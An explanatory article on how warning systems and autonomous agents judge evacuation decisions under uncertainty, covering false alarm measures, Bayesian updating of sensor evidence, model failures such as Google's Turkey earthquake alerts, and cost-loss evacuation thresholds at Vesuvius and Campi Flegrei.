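# How Autonomous Agents Should Decide on Emergency Evacuation Under Uncertainty

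## What an evacuation decision involves and where machines take part

An emergency evacuation is the urgent movement of people out of a place that a hazard threatens or has already struck. It can involve one office floor during a fire or a coastal city ahead of a hurricane. Evacuation is one kind of protective action, which is anything authorities tell people to do to avoid harm. Other kinds include taking cover under a table and sheltering in place, which means staying inside a building because leaving is more dangerous. Emergency managers distinguish an evacuation warning, a notice to get ready, from an evacuation order, an instruction to leave at once.

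Someone has to choose among these options before the facts are known. Ordering an evacuation can put thousands of people on the roads for a danger that never comes, and some of them may die in crashes or because they were too frail to travel, but giving no order can leave them in the path of a real one. Software and robots now do parts of this work. Those that take in information and choose actions without a person directing each action are called autonomous agents.

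### One decision from start to finish

Suppose that at two in the afternoon a camera on a ridge photographs smoke 8 km upwind of a town of 4,000 people. Software flags the image, and a dispatcher checks it and confirms a fire. The next job is to estimate where the fire will be and when. At 2 km an hour, it would reach the first houses in four hours, or in two if the wind strengthens and the fire's speed doubles. An agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to such possibilities, perhaps 70% for the slow fire, 20% for the fast one and 10% for a fire that never reaches the town.

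The county now has to compare lead time, which runs from the decision to the arrival of the danger, with clearance time, which is how long it takes to warn people, let them prepare and get them all out. Clearing this town might take two and a half hours. If the fire is slow, the county can wait an hour and a half and still empty the town. If the fire is fast, it will arrive half an hour before the last cars are out, even if the county orders the evacuation at once. The most likely forecast is therefore not enough to decide on. Officials also need a decision threshold, the probability of danger above which evacuating is better than staying.

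Once they decide to evacuate, they must choose who goes where. The streets nearest the fire might leave first, the nursing home needs buses, and half the town may have to take a second road to keep the first one moving. People then have to receive the order, understand it and believe it. They also need guidance on the way, because a crash can close a road that was open when they set out. The estimate of the fire also keeps changing. If a drone finds that the fire has jumped a creek, the order may have to cover more streets, or the last households may be safer indoors than in a queue of cars. Early mistakes affect the later steps, so if the fire is plotted in the wrong valley, the timing, routes and wording of the order will be wrong even if everything after that is done well.

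### How much time each hazard allows

ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates on the West Coast, detects earthquakes that have already begun and tries to warn people before strong shaking arrives. McGuire, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Warning Times from the ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System*, estimate the delay before the first message at about 4 to 20 seconds. In most Pacific Northwest earthquakes, people then have a few seconds before strong shaking starts. Warnings of 50 to 80 seconds are possible only in the largest offshore earthquakes and far from the epicentre, and places close to the epicentre get no warning. People cannot empty a building in a few seconds, and trying to is dangerous. In the 2001 Nisqually earthquake in Washington State, falls caused most of the reported injuries, commonly as people were leaving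 buildings, and bricks struck some who had got out. The usual advice is to drop, cover and hold on.

According to ULSE, a safety standards organisation, people have roughly three minutes to escape a burning house today, down from 17 in the 1980s, largely because synthetic furnishings burn much faster than cotton and wood. In one test, an e-scooter battery fire engulfed a bedroom in under 30 seconds.

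Wildfires usually give hours of warning, though a wind-driven fire that starts at the edge of a town may give far less. Hurricanes give days. US forecasters issue a hurricane watch 48 hours before they expect tropical-storm-force winds and a warning 36 hours before, according to Porter Fire Department's *Know the difference between a hurricane “watch” and “warning”*. Evacuating a big coastal city can take much of that time, so officials may have to decide while the storm could still turn away. A volcano can produce small earthquakes, gas and swelling ground for weeks and then not erupt, so the hard decision is often how long to keep people out of their homes.

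The time available limits what a person can do. When there are only seconds, people have to set the rule in advance and let a machine apply it. A committee can meet if there are days to decide, and software only has to supply maps and timings. The division of work is harder to settle for building fires and wildfires, which fall between these cases.

### Four outcomes and two measures of false alarms

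Every occasion on which an agent could give an order ends in one of four ways. Suppose an agent watches over a district on 1,000 separate occasions, ten of which turn out to be dangerous:

| | Danger came | No danger came | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order given** | 8 (correct order) | 12 (false alarm) | 20 |
| **No order given** | 2 (miss) | 978 (correct silence) | 980 |
| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

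An order that comes too late to use counts as a miss.

The false alarm ratio is the share of orders that were false, which is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of quiet occasions on which the agent gave an order anyway, which is 12 out of 990, or 1.2%. An engineer who reports only the rate can make this record look excellent, but residents experience the ratio, because they remember the times they packed the car and nothing happened.

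The two differ so much because danger is rare. If the same agent, which catches 80% of dangers and gives a false order on 1.2% of quiet occasions, were moved to a district where 100 occasions in 1,000 are dangerous, it would give about 80 correct orders and 11 false ones, and the ratio would fall from 60% to 12%. Applying a false alarm ratio from one place to another therefore requires knowing how common the danger is in each.

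Overall accuracy is a worse guide than either. The agent in the table is right 98.6% of the time, but an agent that never ordered anyone to leave would be right 99% of the time while missing every danger. The same problem arose with real forecasts in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley began predicting tornadoes for regions of the eastern United States. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, lists 28 correct forecasts of a tornado, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of none. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley's false alarm ratio was 72%, and his false alarm rate works out at 2.6%.

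Specialists also confuse the two terms. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) gave the "false alarm rate" of US tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, but that figure is the false alarm ratio. It means that only about one warning in four came true. Two years later they published a correction, *Corrigendum* (2009), headed "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?" Comparing two warning systems therefore requires checking which total the false alarms were divided by.

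### What each kind of machine decides

Detectors and cameras only flag readings or images that look like a fire. About 1,800 AI-equipped cameras run on Alert West, a platform that fire agencies, universities and utilities share. In 2025 its software alerted officials to more than 900 new fires in California before anyone reported them, according to Axios' *How AI helps spot wildfires before 911 calls* (2026). Human operators review the alerts before they send crews. The 900 fires are all successes, and nobody can calculate either false alarm measure without the number of false alerts and missed fires. *Wildfire Management* (Howard, 2025), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency, describes some of the gaps in coverage. Cameras miss fires behind ridges, sensors may need dense networks to keep false alarms down, and a satellite in low orbit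 passes over a fire briefly and takes more than an hour to return.

Automatic alert systems go further and send the message themselves. USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning Overview* explains that when an earthquake passes set thresholds, ShakeAlert issues a message that can also slow trains, close valves or start a public announcement. The system alerts people who can expect only weak or moderate shaking, because waiting until strong shaking was certain would use up the warning time. McGuire and colleagues note that many recipients will never feel strong shaking. This tradeoff is reasonable when people only have to get under a table for a minute, but much worse when a whole town has to evacuate.

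Building guidance systems choose a route. *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires*, released in June 2026 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal laboratory, describes Safe Step, NIST's model for electronic exit signs that can change direction during a fire. The model learns by trial and error on simulated fires. It estimates the dose of toxic gas a person would take in on each route, allowing for the fire's growth as they walk, and picks the route with the lowest dose. A conventional shortest-path program uses present conditions, so it may send someone across a hallway that fills with smoke before they reach the door, when Safe Step would send them to a more distant exit. Safe Step so far handles only single-storey floor plans, and NIST's researchers expect such technology to start appearing in five to ten years. *GPEvac* (2026) applies trial-and-error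 learning to shootings, using screens and exit signs to steer people away from a moving attacker.

Drones and robots decide where to go and, in some designs, what to do when they arrive. Hossain (2026) reports in *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* that US federal agencies already use drones to map fires, find hotspots and ignite controlled burns, while ground robots are still being tested. Robots that lead people out are at an earlier stage. *An effective control of large systems of active particles* (2025) trains a robot leader to guide a simulated crowd to an exit.

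Planning software does the calculations, and an official makes the decision. FEMA's *HURREVAC* (2024) describes a free tool from the Federal Emergency Management Agency that combines hurricane forecasts and storm surge models with local clearance times to help a county work out when it would have to start moving people. FireRescue1's *CAL FIRE turns to AI mapping to sharpen wildfire planning* (2026) reports that California's state fire agency, CAL FIRE, has turned to AI to map buildings, cleared ground around houses and evacuation routes across 31 million acres.

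Language-model agents, the newest kind, are large language models that plan and act through tools or commands, and a single agent can help with nearly every step of the decision. *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (2026) presents BEACON, a phone app that starts from the user's location and scores the danger by distance from the fire. It raises the score when a weather model shows hot, dry, gusty wind blowing towards the user. It then plots a route around the fire, with stops to collect relatives if needed, and a chatbot gives directions in the user's language along with a household checklist. The danger score and the route come from components separate from the chatbot, which is sensible given the limits of language models. *Empowering LLM Agents with Geospatial Awareness* (2025) noted that general language models could describe how a wildfire behaves but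 struggled to forecast quantities such as the heat it gives off, and addressed this by supplying the model with structured map and environmental data.

### AI in wildfire response in 2026

AI is part of wildfire monitoring, detection and the distribution of information across the US, but fire officials still direct "the strategy and action", according to Jason Fallon, who heads wildland fire intelligence at the U.S. Wildland Fire Service (Falconer, 2026, *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response*). To explain why, Fallon said that during an evacuation a local fire captain might know that the people at the end of a road have no vehicles and need help to leave, information that a model might lack.

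Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington and colleagues are building a system to advise on firefighting strategy. It predicts how several fires will develop over two weeks under different levels of firefighting, then recommends where to send crews. Fallon thought such work could help but said nobody yet knows how much.

In the GAO testimony (GAO-25-108589), Howard expected AI to speed up forecasts and flag doubtful data for people to check. She also warned that inaccurate information from an AI tool can lead to loss of life and property, and that there are too few records of rare events to train models to forecast extreme fires reliably. The fires that force whole towns to evacuate are the extreme ones, so models have the least training data for the cases where their errors do the most harm. Howard wanted testing to continue, including in real operations, and wanted trained people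 to interpret the results.

Some developers see the shortage of trained people as the reason to use AI. Thomas Grübler, co-founder of the fire-monitoring company OroraTech, told the aviation magazine Vertical that experienced analysts can forecast a fire's spread in their heads, but many organisations now facing wildfires have no such analysts. For these organisations, a fair comparison is between an AI forecast and no forecast. The argument is strong, although an organisation without experts is also the least likely to notice when the forecast is wrong.

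The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) is developing a system intended to speed up the work around the expert without replacing them. Caltech's *mITRAR*, published in July 2026, describes software that gathers readings from an agency's existing sensors and offers the fire commander several possible responses. Caltech's researchers began work on combining sensors before the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 and turned the project towards wildfire afterwards. In their plan, palm-sized sensors along the edge of a city would detect heat, gas or smoke, and an alert would launch a small drone to check for a false alarm and locate the fire. mITRAR would then propose options, and the commander could ask for the reasoning behind each one, which might be that two engines are low on water and no helicopter is free. The software also runs on devices in the field, so it can keep working if the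 mobile network fails. Caltech's *Technology Platform* states that the system does not replace the commander's judgement.

On 21 May 2026, the team demonstrated the system to Southern California fire agencies at San Bernardino International Airport. A sensor detected smoke, a scout drone flew to it, mITRAR offered several responses, and the person in charge chose to send a larger drone carrying water. The closest the demonstration came to an evacuation was when a driverless buggy collected a "passenger" from a slope. A chief deputy of the Los Angeles County Fire Department saw great potential in constantly updated predictions, recalling that high winds had kept aircraft from tracking the Eaton Fire, which devastated Altadena in 2025. But the smoke rose only a few feet from the sensor, and the people watching expected it. It is still unknown how often the network would raise a false alarm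 on an ordinary windy day or miss a fire in a canyon.

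## Estimating the danger from incomplete data

An agent seldom observes a danger directly. It receives a smoke reading, a phone call or a satellite image that is already an hour old, and it has to combine them into a belief. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this:

P(fire | alarm) = P(alarm | fire) × P(fire) ÷ P(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given". P(fire) is the prior, the probability of fire the agent assigned before the alarm. P(alarm) is the total probability of an alarm, with or without a fire.

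In a building where the prior probability of fire in a given period is 1%, a detector might sound in 95% of periods with a fire and 5% of periods without one. Over 10,000 periods, it would sound in about 95 of the 100 periods with a fire and 495 of the 9,900 without one. Only 95 of the 590 alarms would come from fires, so one alarm raises the probability of fire from 1% to about 16%.

The calculation is easier to repeat using odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and each new report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of that report if there is a fire divided by its probability if there is not. It is 95 ÷ 5, or 19, for an alarm from this detector and 5 ÷ 95, or 1/19, for silence from a working detector.

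| Evidence | Odds of fire | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One alarm | 19 to 99 | 16% |
| Two independent alarms | 361 to 99 | 78% |
| One alarm, and silence from a second working detector | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One alarm where the prior was 10% | 19 to 9 | 68% |

Conflicting reports therefore need no special treatment. An alarm and a silence of equal evidential strength cancel out, leaving the agent's estimate unchanged. The prior matters as much as the alarm. For example, if welders are working in the building and the prior probability of fire is 10%, a single alarm makes a fire more likely than not.

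A report of no fire is evidence against one only if the sensor could have detected it. If a ridge blocks a camera's view, the camera sends the same picture whether or not there is a fire, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent should not change its estimate. Before using an old report, the agent must estimate what has happened since, and the range of places where the fire could be widens as the report ages. If a satellite photographed a fire an hour ago, the front may now be 2 km closer to the town, or 4 km if the wind has strengthened.

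### Two alarms with one cause

The rise from 16% to 78% depends on the two detectors making their mistakes independently. If both hang outside a shower room and the same steam always sets off both, the second alarm adds no information and the probability stays at about 16%. If the second detector sounds in 80% of the first one's false alarms, two alarms raise the probability to 19%. If it sounds in only a quarter of them, two alarms raise it to 42%.

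On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert, the West Coast earthquake warning system, issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the software had misread data from five seismometers. Three gave false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres were malfunctioning, a fourth was faulty, and a fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise. Data from all five stations appeared to indicate an earthquake, but the three on the malfunctioning link should have counted as little more than one because they shared a source of error.

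Designers can reduce the risk of several sensors giving the same false alarm by combining different kinds, such as a smoke detector and a carbon monoxide detector, since steam is unlikely to set off both. The same caution applies to reports from people, because ten callers who have all read the same social media post provide about as much evidence as one.

### When a sensor goes silent

A sensor can stop reporting because its battery is flat or because a wildfire has reached it. Suppose a hillside sensor drops out in 2% of ordinary hours and in 40% of the hours when fire reaches it. Its silence then has a likelihood ratio of 20, slightly higher than the smoke alarm's, and raises a 1% prior probability of fire to 17%. A program that records the missing message as "no alarm" might instead multiply the odds by 1/19 and arrive at 0.05%. This error is most likely to kill people when the hazard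 destroys sensors, because readings then disappear first where the danger is greatest.

WUFT's *Graphics* (2025) shows that during the Texas floods of 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River gauge nearest Camp Mystic recorded a rise of more than 25 feet in two hours, then sent nothing for the rest of the day. Around midday, USGS's *PROJECT ALERT NOTICE (TX) Heavy Rainfall Overnight* (2025) listed it as the only gauge not reporting and noted that crews could not reach the site. An agent that kept using the last reading would have treated the river as high but steady. After such a rise, it would have been safer to assume that the flood had disabled the gauge and that the water might still be climbing.

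Coastal gauges in Japan failed in a similar way during the tsunami of March 2011. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) gives the height at Ofunato as 8.0 metres "or higher", because the waves washed away or damaged measuring stations and cut off their data. Later surveys around the station found traces of water up to 16 metres. An agent should therefore store the last reading from a destroyed gauge as a minimum.

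Most sensors that stop reporting have an ordinary fault, such as a flat battery, and an agent that treated every one as a fire would raise too many false alarms to be useful. The pattern of failures can help identify the cause. Sensors that fail one after another in the direction of the wind suggest a moving fire, while a whole county's sensors failing in the same second suggest a server fault. Each sensor should also send a regular message to confirm that it works. If it transmits only when it detects smoke, the agent can't tell whether a silent sensor is safe or burnt.

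### Breaking one hard probability into easier ones

Some dangers have no detector with a known error rate. For example, nobody has a record of how often a particular volcano overruns a particular town in a given month. Volcanologists instead estimate the probability with an event tree, which splits the event into a chain of steps, each conditional on the one before.

Suppose a volcano is showing signs of unrest, and scientists put the chance that rising magma is the cause at 50%. If it is, they give a 20% chance of an eruption within a month. They think 40% of such eruptions would produce pyroclastic flows, which are fast avalanches of hot gas and ash, and that half of those flows would reach the town. The probability that a flow reaches the town within a month is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2%. If new gas measurements raise the first figure to 90%, the other figures stay the same and the result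 becomes 3.6%. Splitting the estimate into steps lets specialists each supply the step they know about, and lets two teams that disagree find which step they disagree on.

Records from other volcanoes can inform a step in the estimate. In *Global link between deformation and volcanic eruption quantified by satellite imagery*, Biggs, Ebmeier and colleagues (2014) examined 198 volcanoes that satellites had observed for 18 years. The ground deformed at 54 of them, and 25 of those erupted. Of the other 144, 94% did not erupt. Deformation was therefore about four times as common at volcanoes that erupted as at those that did not, a likelihood ratio of about 4. This is useful evidence but much weaker than the smoke alarm, which has a ratio of 19, and an association over 18 years is little help in deciding whether people should leave this week.

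A Bayesian event tree gives each step a spread of possible probabilities and updates the spread as data arrive. *Operational eruption forecasting at high-risk volcanoes* describes such a model for Campi Flegrei, a large volcanic crater beside Naples. The model uses the Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that narrows as cases accumulate. Suppose three of ten comparable episodes ended in eruption. If all values were treated as equally likely at the start, the estimate is 33%, with a 90% range of 14% to 56%. If 30 of 100 episodes ended in eruption, the estimate would be 30%, with a range of about 23% to 38%.

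*The Longevity of Lava Dome Eruptions* (2015) gives a 33.7% chance that the eruption of Sinabung, an Indonesian volcano, would last at least ten more years, with a 90% range of 17.8% to 49.8%. For Soufrière Hills in Montserrat, the chance is 75.5% and the range is narrower, 64.8% to 84.2%, mainly because that eruption had already lasted longer. For a single decision that cannot wait, the average is often enough. The width of the range helps determine whether another observation is worth having, because it indicates how far new data could move the estimate.

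Uncertainty also builds up along the chain. If all four figures in the invented example were 50% higher, the 2% would become 10%. Errors in different steps often offset one another, but they may not if the same experts supplied every figure and were too cautious throughout.

Volcanologists drew up event trees eight times during the crisis at Mount Agung in Bali, according to *The 2017–19 activity at Mount Agung in Bali (Indonesia)*. They put the chance of an eruption within two weeks at 50% on 20 September 2017, 70% on 23 September and 60% on 2 October, with a margin of ten percentage points either way because they lacked gas and deformation data. Agung did not erupt until 21 November, after all three periods had ended. The forecasts could still have been sound, since events with a 60% or 70% chance often fail to happen. The three periods also overlapped, so they amount to little more than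 one test.

*Forecasting the evolution of the current unrest of Campi Flegrei* (Crescentini and Galluzzo, 2025) reports a "not negligible" chance that shallow magma was driving the current unrest, although the monthly probability of eruption stayed constant overall. An agent given only the overall eruption probability would have missed the possible role of magma. However, the model's settings came from experts' judgements in 2015, so the constant probability partly reflects what they believed then.

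The agent should report small probabilities even when they seem too small to mention. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, observe that a 5% chance of a pyroclastic flow may not seem enough for a volcanologist to call for an evacuation, while a resident may find it intolerable. The probability that should trigger an evacuation order depends on how harmful each mistake would be, so the agent should not adjust its estimate to suit the decision.

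### Sensor error and model error

A sensor error is a wrong reading, while a model error is a wrong conclusion from readings that may all be correct. Adding sensors can reduce the effect of a sensor error, but it doesn't correct a model error if the same faulty calculation processes all their data.

The 2011 earthquake in Japan had a magnitude of 9.0. Three minutes after it began, the Japan Meteorological Agency estimated the magnitude at 7.9 and forecast tsunami heights of 6 metres for Miyagi and 3 metres for Iwate and Fukushima. Its quick method measured waves with periods of up to about five seconds, and above magnitude 8 these waves barely grow with the size of the earthquake. The reading was therefore almost as likely from a magnitude 9 earthquake as from a magnitude 8, so it was poor evidence against the larger one. The agency accepted the figure because it matched the magnitude of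 7 to 8 that researchers expected in that area.

The agency could not make its usual 15-minute recalculation because the shaking had driven most of its more precise seismometers beyond their limits. It did not raise the Miyagi forecast to over 10 metres until 28 minutes after the earthquake, after a GPS buoy off the coast had recorded the sea rising sharply. By then, some people may have delayed leaving because of the low forecast or an announced first wave of 0.2 metres.

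Since 2013, the agency has based its first warning on the largest earthquake it considers possible in the area whenever it suspects that its first estimate is too low. It describes the expected wave as "Huge" and gives heights in metres later. It does this because a second warning may never arrive if the power fails. The agency also stopped publishing exact heights for small early waves while a major warning is in force.

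Volcano models can also give poor forecasts because of their settings. One widely used event-tree program gives equal weight by default to prior knowledge and current monitoring. Wild, Bebbington and Lindsay (2022), in *Short-Term Eruption Forecasting for Crisis Decision-Support in the Auckland Volcanic Field*, found that this default did not usefully forecast where an eruption would break out across Auckland's scattered volcanoes. When combined with a cost-benefit analysis, the forecasts put areas far from any warning signs inside the evacuation zone.

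During an emergency, a faulty sensor's readings usually differ from those of its neighbours, while a faulty model tends to be wrong in the same direction everywhere, with water arriving higher than forecast at one gauge after another. An instrument that measures something different, like the GPS buoy, can expose either error. Afterwards, engineers can run the recorded data through a better model. For the 2011 earthquake, a method that calculates ground movement from accelerometers estimates a magnitude of 8.8 within 140 seconds, so the instruments had recorded enough to show the danger before the first warning went out.

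### Google's alerts in Turkey, February 2023

*Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) describes a system that uses phones as seismometers. When a stationary phone senses the first, faster waves of an earthquake, it sends a signal and its rough location to Google's servers. The servers compare signals from many phones, estimate the earthquake's position and magnitude, and alert people before the slower, more damaging waves arrive, with no human approving each alert. The system sends a "Be Aware" alert for light shaking and a "Take Action" alert for stronger shaking. The "Take Action" alert fills the screen and plays a loud sound even on a phone set to Do Not Disturb.

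At 04:17 on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Turkey while most people were asleep. This earthquake and a second one later that day killed more than 55,000 people. Google's Android earthquake alert system first estimated the magnitude at 4.5, 7.1 seconds after the first earthquake began, and its estimate never rose above 4.9, according to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the earthquake released roughly 22,000 times as much energy as a magnitude 4.9 earthquake would.

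BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google's alert system sent 469 Take Action alerts for the first earthquake, though ten million people within 98 miles of the epicentre could have received one, with up to 35 seconds' warning. About half a million people got a weaker alert, which would not have overridden Do Not Disturb. For the second earthquake, of magnitude 7.5, the system's estimate peaked at 6.3, and it sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under four million weaker ones.

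The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* summarises the three causes of the failure that Google's researchers found. The first was a model error, as the algorithm used only ten seconds of data although the fault kept breaking for close to 80 seconds. The second was sensor error, as too many phones supplied noisy or late readings. The third was interference from the system's own weaker alerts, which made phones vibrate and contaminated the readings it needed to correct its estimate.

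Google lengthened the window to 30 seconds, became more selective about which phones to use and stopped the weaker alert from vibrating. When its researchers ran the first earthquake through the revised algorithm, the estimate began at 4.6 after 6.3 seconds and reached 7.4 after 24 seconds. The simulation produced 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. The phones had therefore recorded enough data to show that the earthquake was very large. But the researchers had revised the algorithm with this earthquake in mind, so the rerun is only weak evidence of how well it would work in the next one. The first estimate was still far too low, which matters most to people near the epicentre, who have the least time.

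Google's public account changed over the same period. Google first said, in a statement quoted by Android Authority, that the system had detected both earthquakes, and suggested that poor connections or sleeping users might explain missed alerts. In 2023 it told the BBC that the system had "performed well". After the researchers published their findings in 2025, Google acknowledged limitations in the algorithms, but said that tuning algorithms for large earthquakes is difficult for every warning system and that its service was meant to supplement national systems. Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines objected that it had taken more than two years to get this information.

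Google described a real difficulty, since a warning has to go out before the earthquake reaches its full size, but a much smaller phone network did better that morning. Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton (2024), in *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*, report that the Earthquake Network app detected the earthquake from just 20 phones and issued its alert 12.8 seconds after the start. The app sets its warning distances from how hard phones shake in the first few seconds, using a relationship drawn from past earthquakes. It warned 382 users of strong shaking, some of them 58 seconds ahead. However, users in Antakya, where the shaking was extreme, were warned of only moderate shaking. New users then overloaded the app's servers, and it missed the second earthquake nine hours later.

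### The system's overall record

*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports that over three years the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month. It sent alerts in 98 countries, for about 60 earthquakes and 18 million phone alerts a month. Among people who gave feedback after receiving an alert, 85% felt shaking, and 36% received the alert before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% after it.

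By March 2024, Google's smartphone earthquake warning system had issued alerts for 1,279 events, and only three were false, according to Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system*. Thunderstorms caused two of the false alerts, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once caused the third. The false alarm ratio was about 0.2%, compared with 76% for US tornado warnings in 2003, though detecting an earthquake that has already begun is easier than forecasting a tornado. In February 2025, the system falsely warned people in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro of a magnitude 5.5 earthquake. Google suspended the service in Brazil, according to Android Central's *Google shuts down its earthquake alerts in Brazil after a warning failure*.

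None of these figures measures misses. The Turkish earthquake does not count as a false alarm, and the survey was attached to the alerts, so people who received none could not answer it. Google has also halved the median error of its first magnitude estimate, from 0.50 to 0.25, but a median over many earthquakes hardly changes when the estimate for a rare, very large one is badly wrong.

A magnitude 6.2 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara in April 2025 tested the system in Turkey again. In *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026), a study led by Google staff, Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues calculate that correct and timely Be Aware alerts covered 90% of the people in the area that shook. The stronger Take Action alert mostly failed because the system's magnitude estimate reached only 6.04, which made the alert zone too small. Of about eight million people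 exposed to moderate or stronger shaking, only 117,000 could have received that alert, 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking reached them, though most of the eight million had already received the weaker one. The system then estimated a strong aftershock at magnitude 4.13 and sent no alert, while other agencies' estimates ranged from 4.7 to 5.9. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that people picking up their phones after the first alert may have reduced the data available.

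Google says the system alerted 11.4 million people during the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026 (Nield, 2026, *Got an Android phone?*). In *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (Harvard EPS, 2026), Mostafa Mousavi, who works on the system, describes videos in which the shaking starts 20 or 30 seconds after the alert. The videos are good evidence that some warnings came in time, but they cannot show how many people received none. In October 2026 Google extended the service from 98 countries and regions to more than 200 (Kerns, 2026, *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter*). Harold Tobin, director of the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, had worried in 2025 that some governments would see Google's service as a reason not to build their own.

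## Setting the probability at which to evacuate

Once an agent has estimated p, the probability of danger, it must decide whether p is high enough to order an evacuation. The usual method is to compare the average harm from each choice. Let C be the harm from evacuating, L the loss if people stay and the danger comes, and s the share of L that evacuating prevents.

If people stay, the expected loss is pL. If they leave, they bear C whether or not the danger comes, plus whatever part of the loss leaving fails to avert, so the expected loss is C + p(1 − s)L. Leaving is at least as good as staying when

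C + p(1 − s)L ≤ pL

Subtracting p(1 − s)L from both sides leaves C ≤ psL, so people should evacuate when

p ≥ C/(sL)

This is the cost-loss rule, and C/(sL) is the decision threshold.

Suppose that evacuating a certain town causes 0.3 deaths on average, through crashes and the strain of moving frail people. If people are still at home when the danger arrives, ten die on average, and leaving in time would save all of them. The threshold probability is therefore 0.3 ÷ 10, or 3%. At a 1% probability of danger, staying causes 0.1 expected deaths and leaving causes 0.3, so people should stay. At 10%, staying causes one expected death, so they should leave.

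A late order raises the threshold because it prevents less of the loss. If leaving would save only six of the ten, the threshold is 5%. If it would save fewer than 0.3, the threshold exceeds 100% and evacuating is never worthwhile.

### Why most orders will be false alarms

If the agent's probabilities are accurate, 97 of every 100 evacuation orders it gives at exactly 3% will be false alarms. It will give some orders at higher probabilities, but high probabilities of danger are rarer than low ones. Suppose the town might need to evacuate on 1,000 separate occasions. The probability of danger is 0.5% on 800 of them, 5% on 180 and 30% on 20, so the town is in danger on 19 of them on average.

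| Threshold | Orders | False alarms | Misses | Deaths from evacuating | Deaths from the danger | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always evacuate | 1,000 | 981 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 3% | 200 | 185 | 4 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 20% | 20 | 14 | 13 | 6 | 130 | 136 |
| Never evacuate | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 190 | 190 |

With the 3% threshold, the false alarm ratio is 92.5%. An official embarrassed by that ratio could raise the threshold to 20% and cut false alarms from 185 to 14, but 36 more people would die. If false alarms also make people slower to obey the next order, that harm should be counted in C, which raises the threshold somewhat.

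A false alarm can damage scientists' reputations, which gives them a personal reason to wait for more certainty. Marzocchi and Woo argue that such caution may suit the scientists but is far from best for the people at risk. They praise the volcanologists at Tungurahua in Ecuador, who chose to give an early alert in 1999 that led to a temporary evacuation and lost them some credibility.

### Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei

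*Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2007) proposed combining an eruption forecast with the cost-loss rule at Vesuvius and settling the rules while the volcano was quiet. Officials then have time to examine the figures, and scientists face less pressure during an emergency.

Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, restated the threshold in terms of the share of evacuees who would owe their lives to the order. Suppose N people evacuate and each loses R in income and other costs, so that C = NR. If a share E of them would owe their lives to the order, and authorities are willing to pay V to save a life, the order averts a loss of NEV. N cancels out, and the threshold is

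R/(VE)

A village and a city therefore have the same threshold if R, V and E are the same in both.

For Vesuvius, Marzocchi and Woo based V on a scheme that offered families €30,000, or about €8,600 a person, to move away from the most dangerous zone. They estimated that a resident had roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption over the next 40 years, so the offer worked out to about €860,000 per life saved, which they rounded down to €800,000. A three-month evacuation would cost about €8,000 a person, so R/V was 1%. In simulations, a pyroclastic flow covered 10% to 20% of the surrounding area, and some residents would not leave in time, so they put E at 10%. Dividing 1% by 10% gave a threshold of 10%.

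The weakest figure is the 1% chance of dying, which they called only indicative. If the true chance were 0.5%, the same offer would imply twice the value per life, and the threshold would fall to about 5%.

At Campi Flegrei, nobody knows where the next vent will open, so Marzocchi and Woo divided the area into squares 1 km across and estimated the chance that a pyroclastic flow would reach each one within a month. They assumed that evacuating a square would save the lives of everyone in it if a flow reached it, so E was 1 and the threshold was 1%.

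This threshold is a tenth of the Vesuvius one, but the two are equivalent if an eruption would kill one resident in ten, because a 10% chance of eruption then gives each resident a 1% chance of death. An agent therefore has to know which event its probability refers to. If it compared the chance of an eruption anywhere with the threshold for a single square, it would evacuate people far too readily.

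The same reasoning can rule out an evacuation in advance. Only a very large eruption of Vesuvius would threaten the outer zone. About one eruption in ten would be that large, so the probability of danger there would be only about 10% even if an eruption were certain. Evacuating the outer zone could be worthwhile only if the order would save the lives of more than 10% of its residents, which Marzocchi and Woo thought unlikely.

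### Auckland's four thresholds

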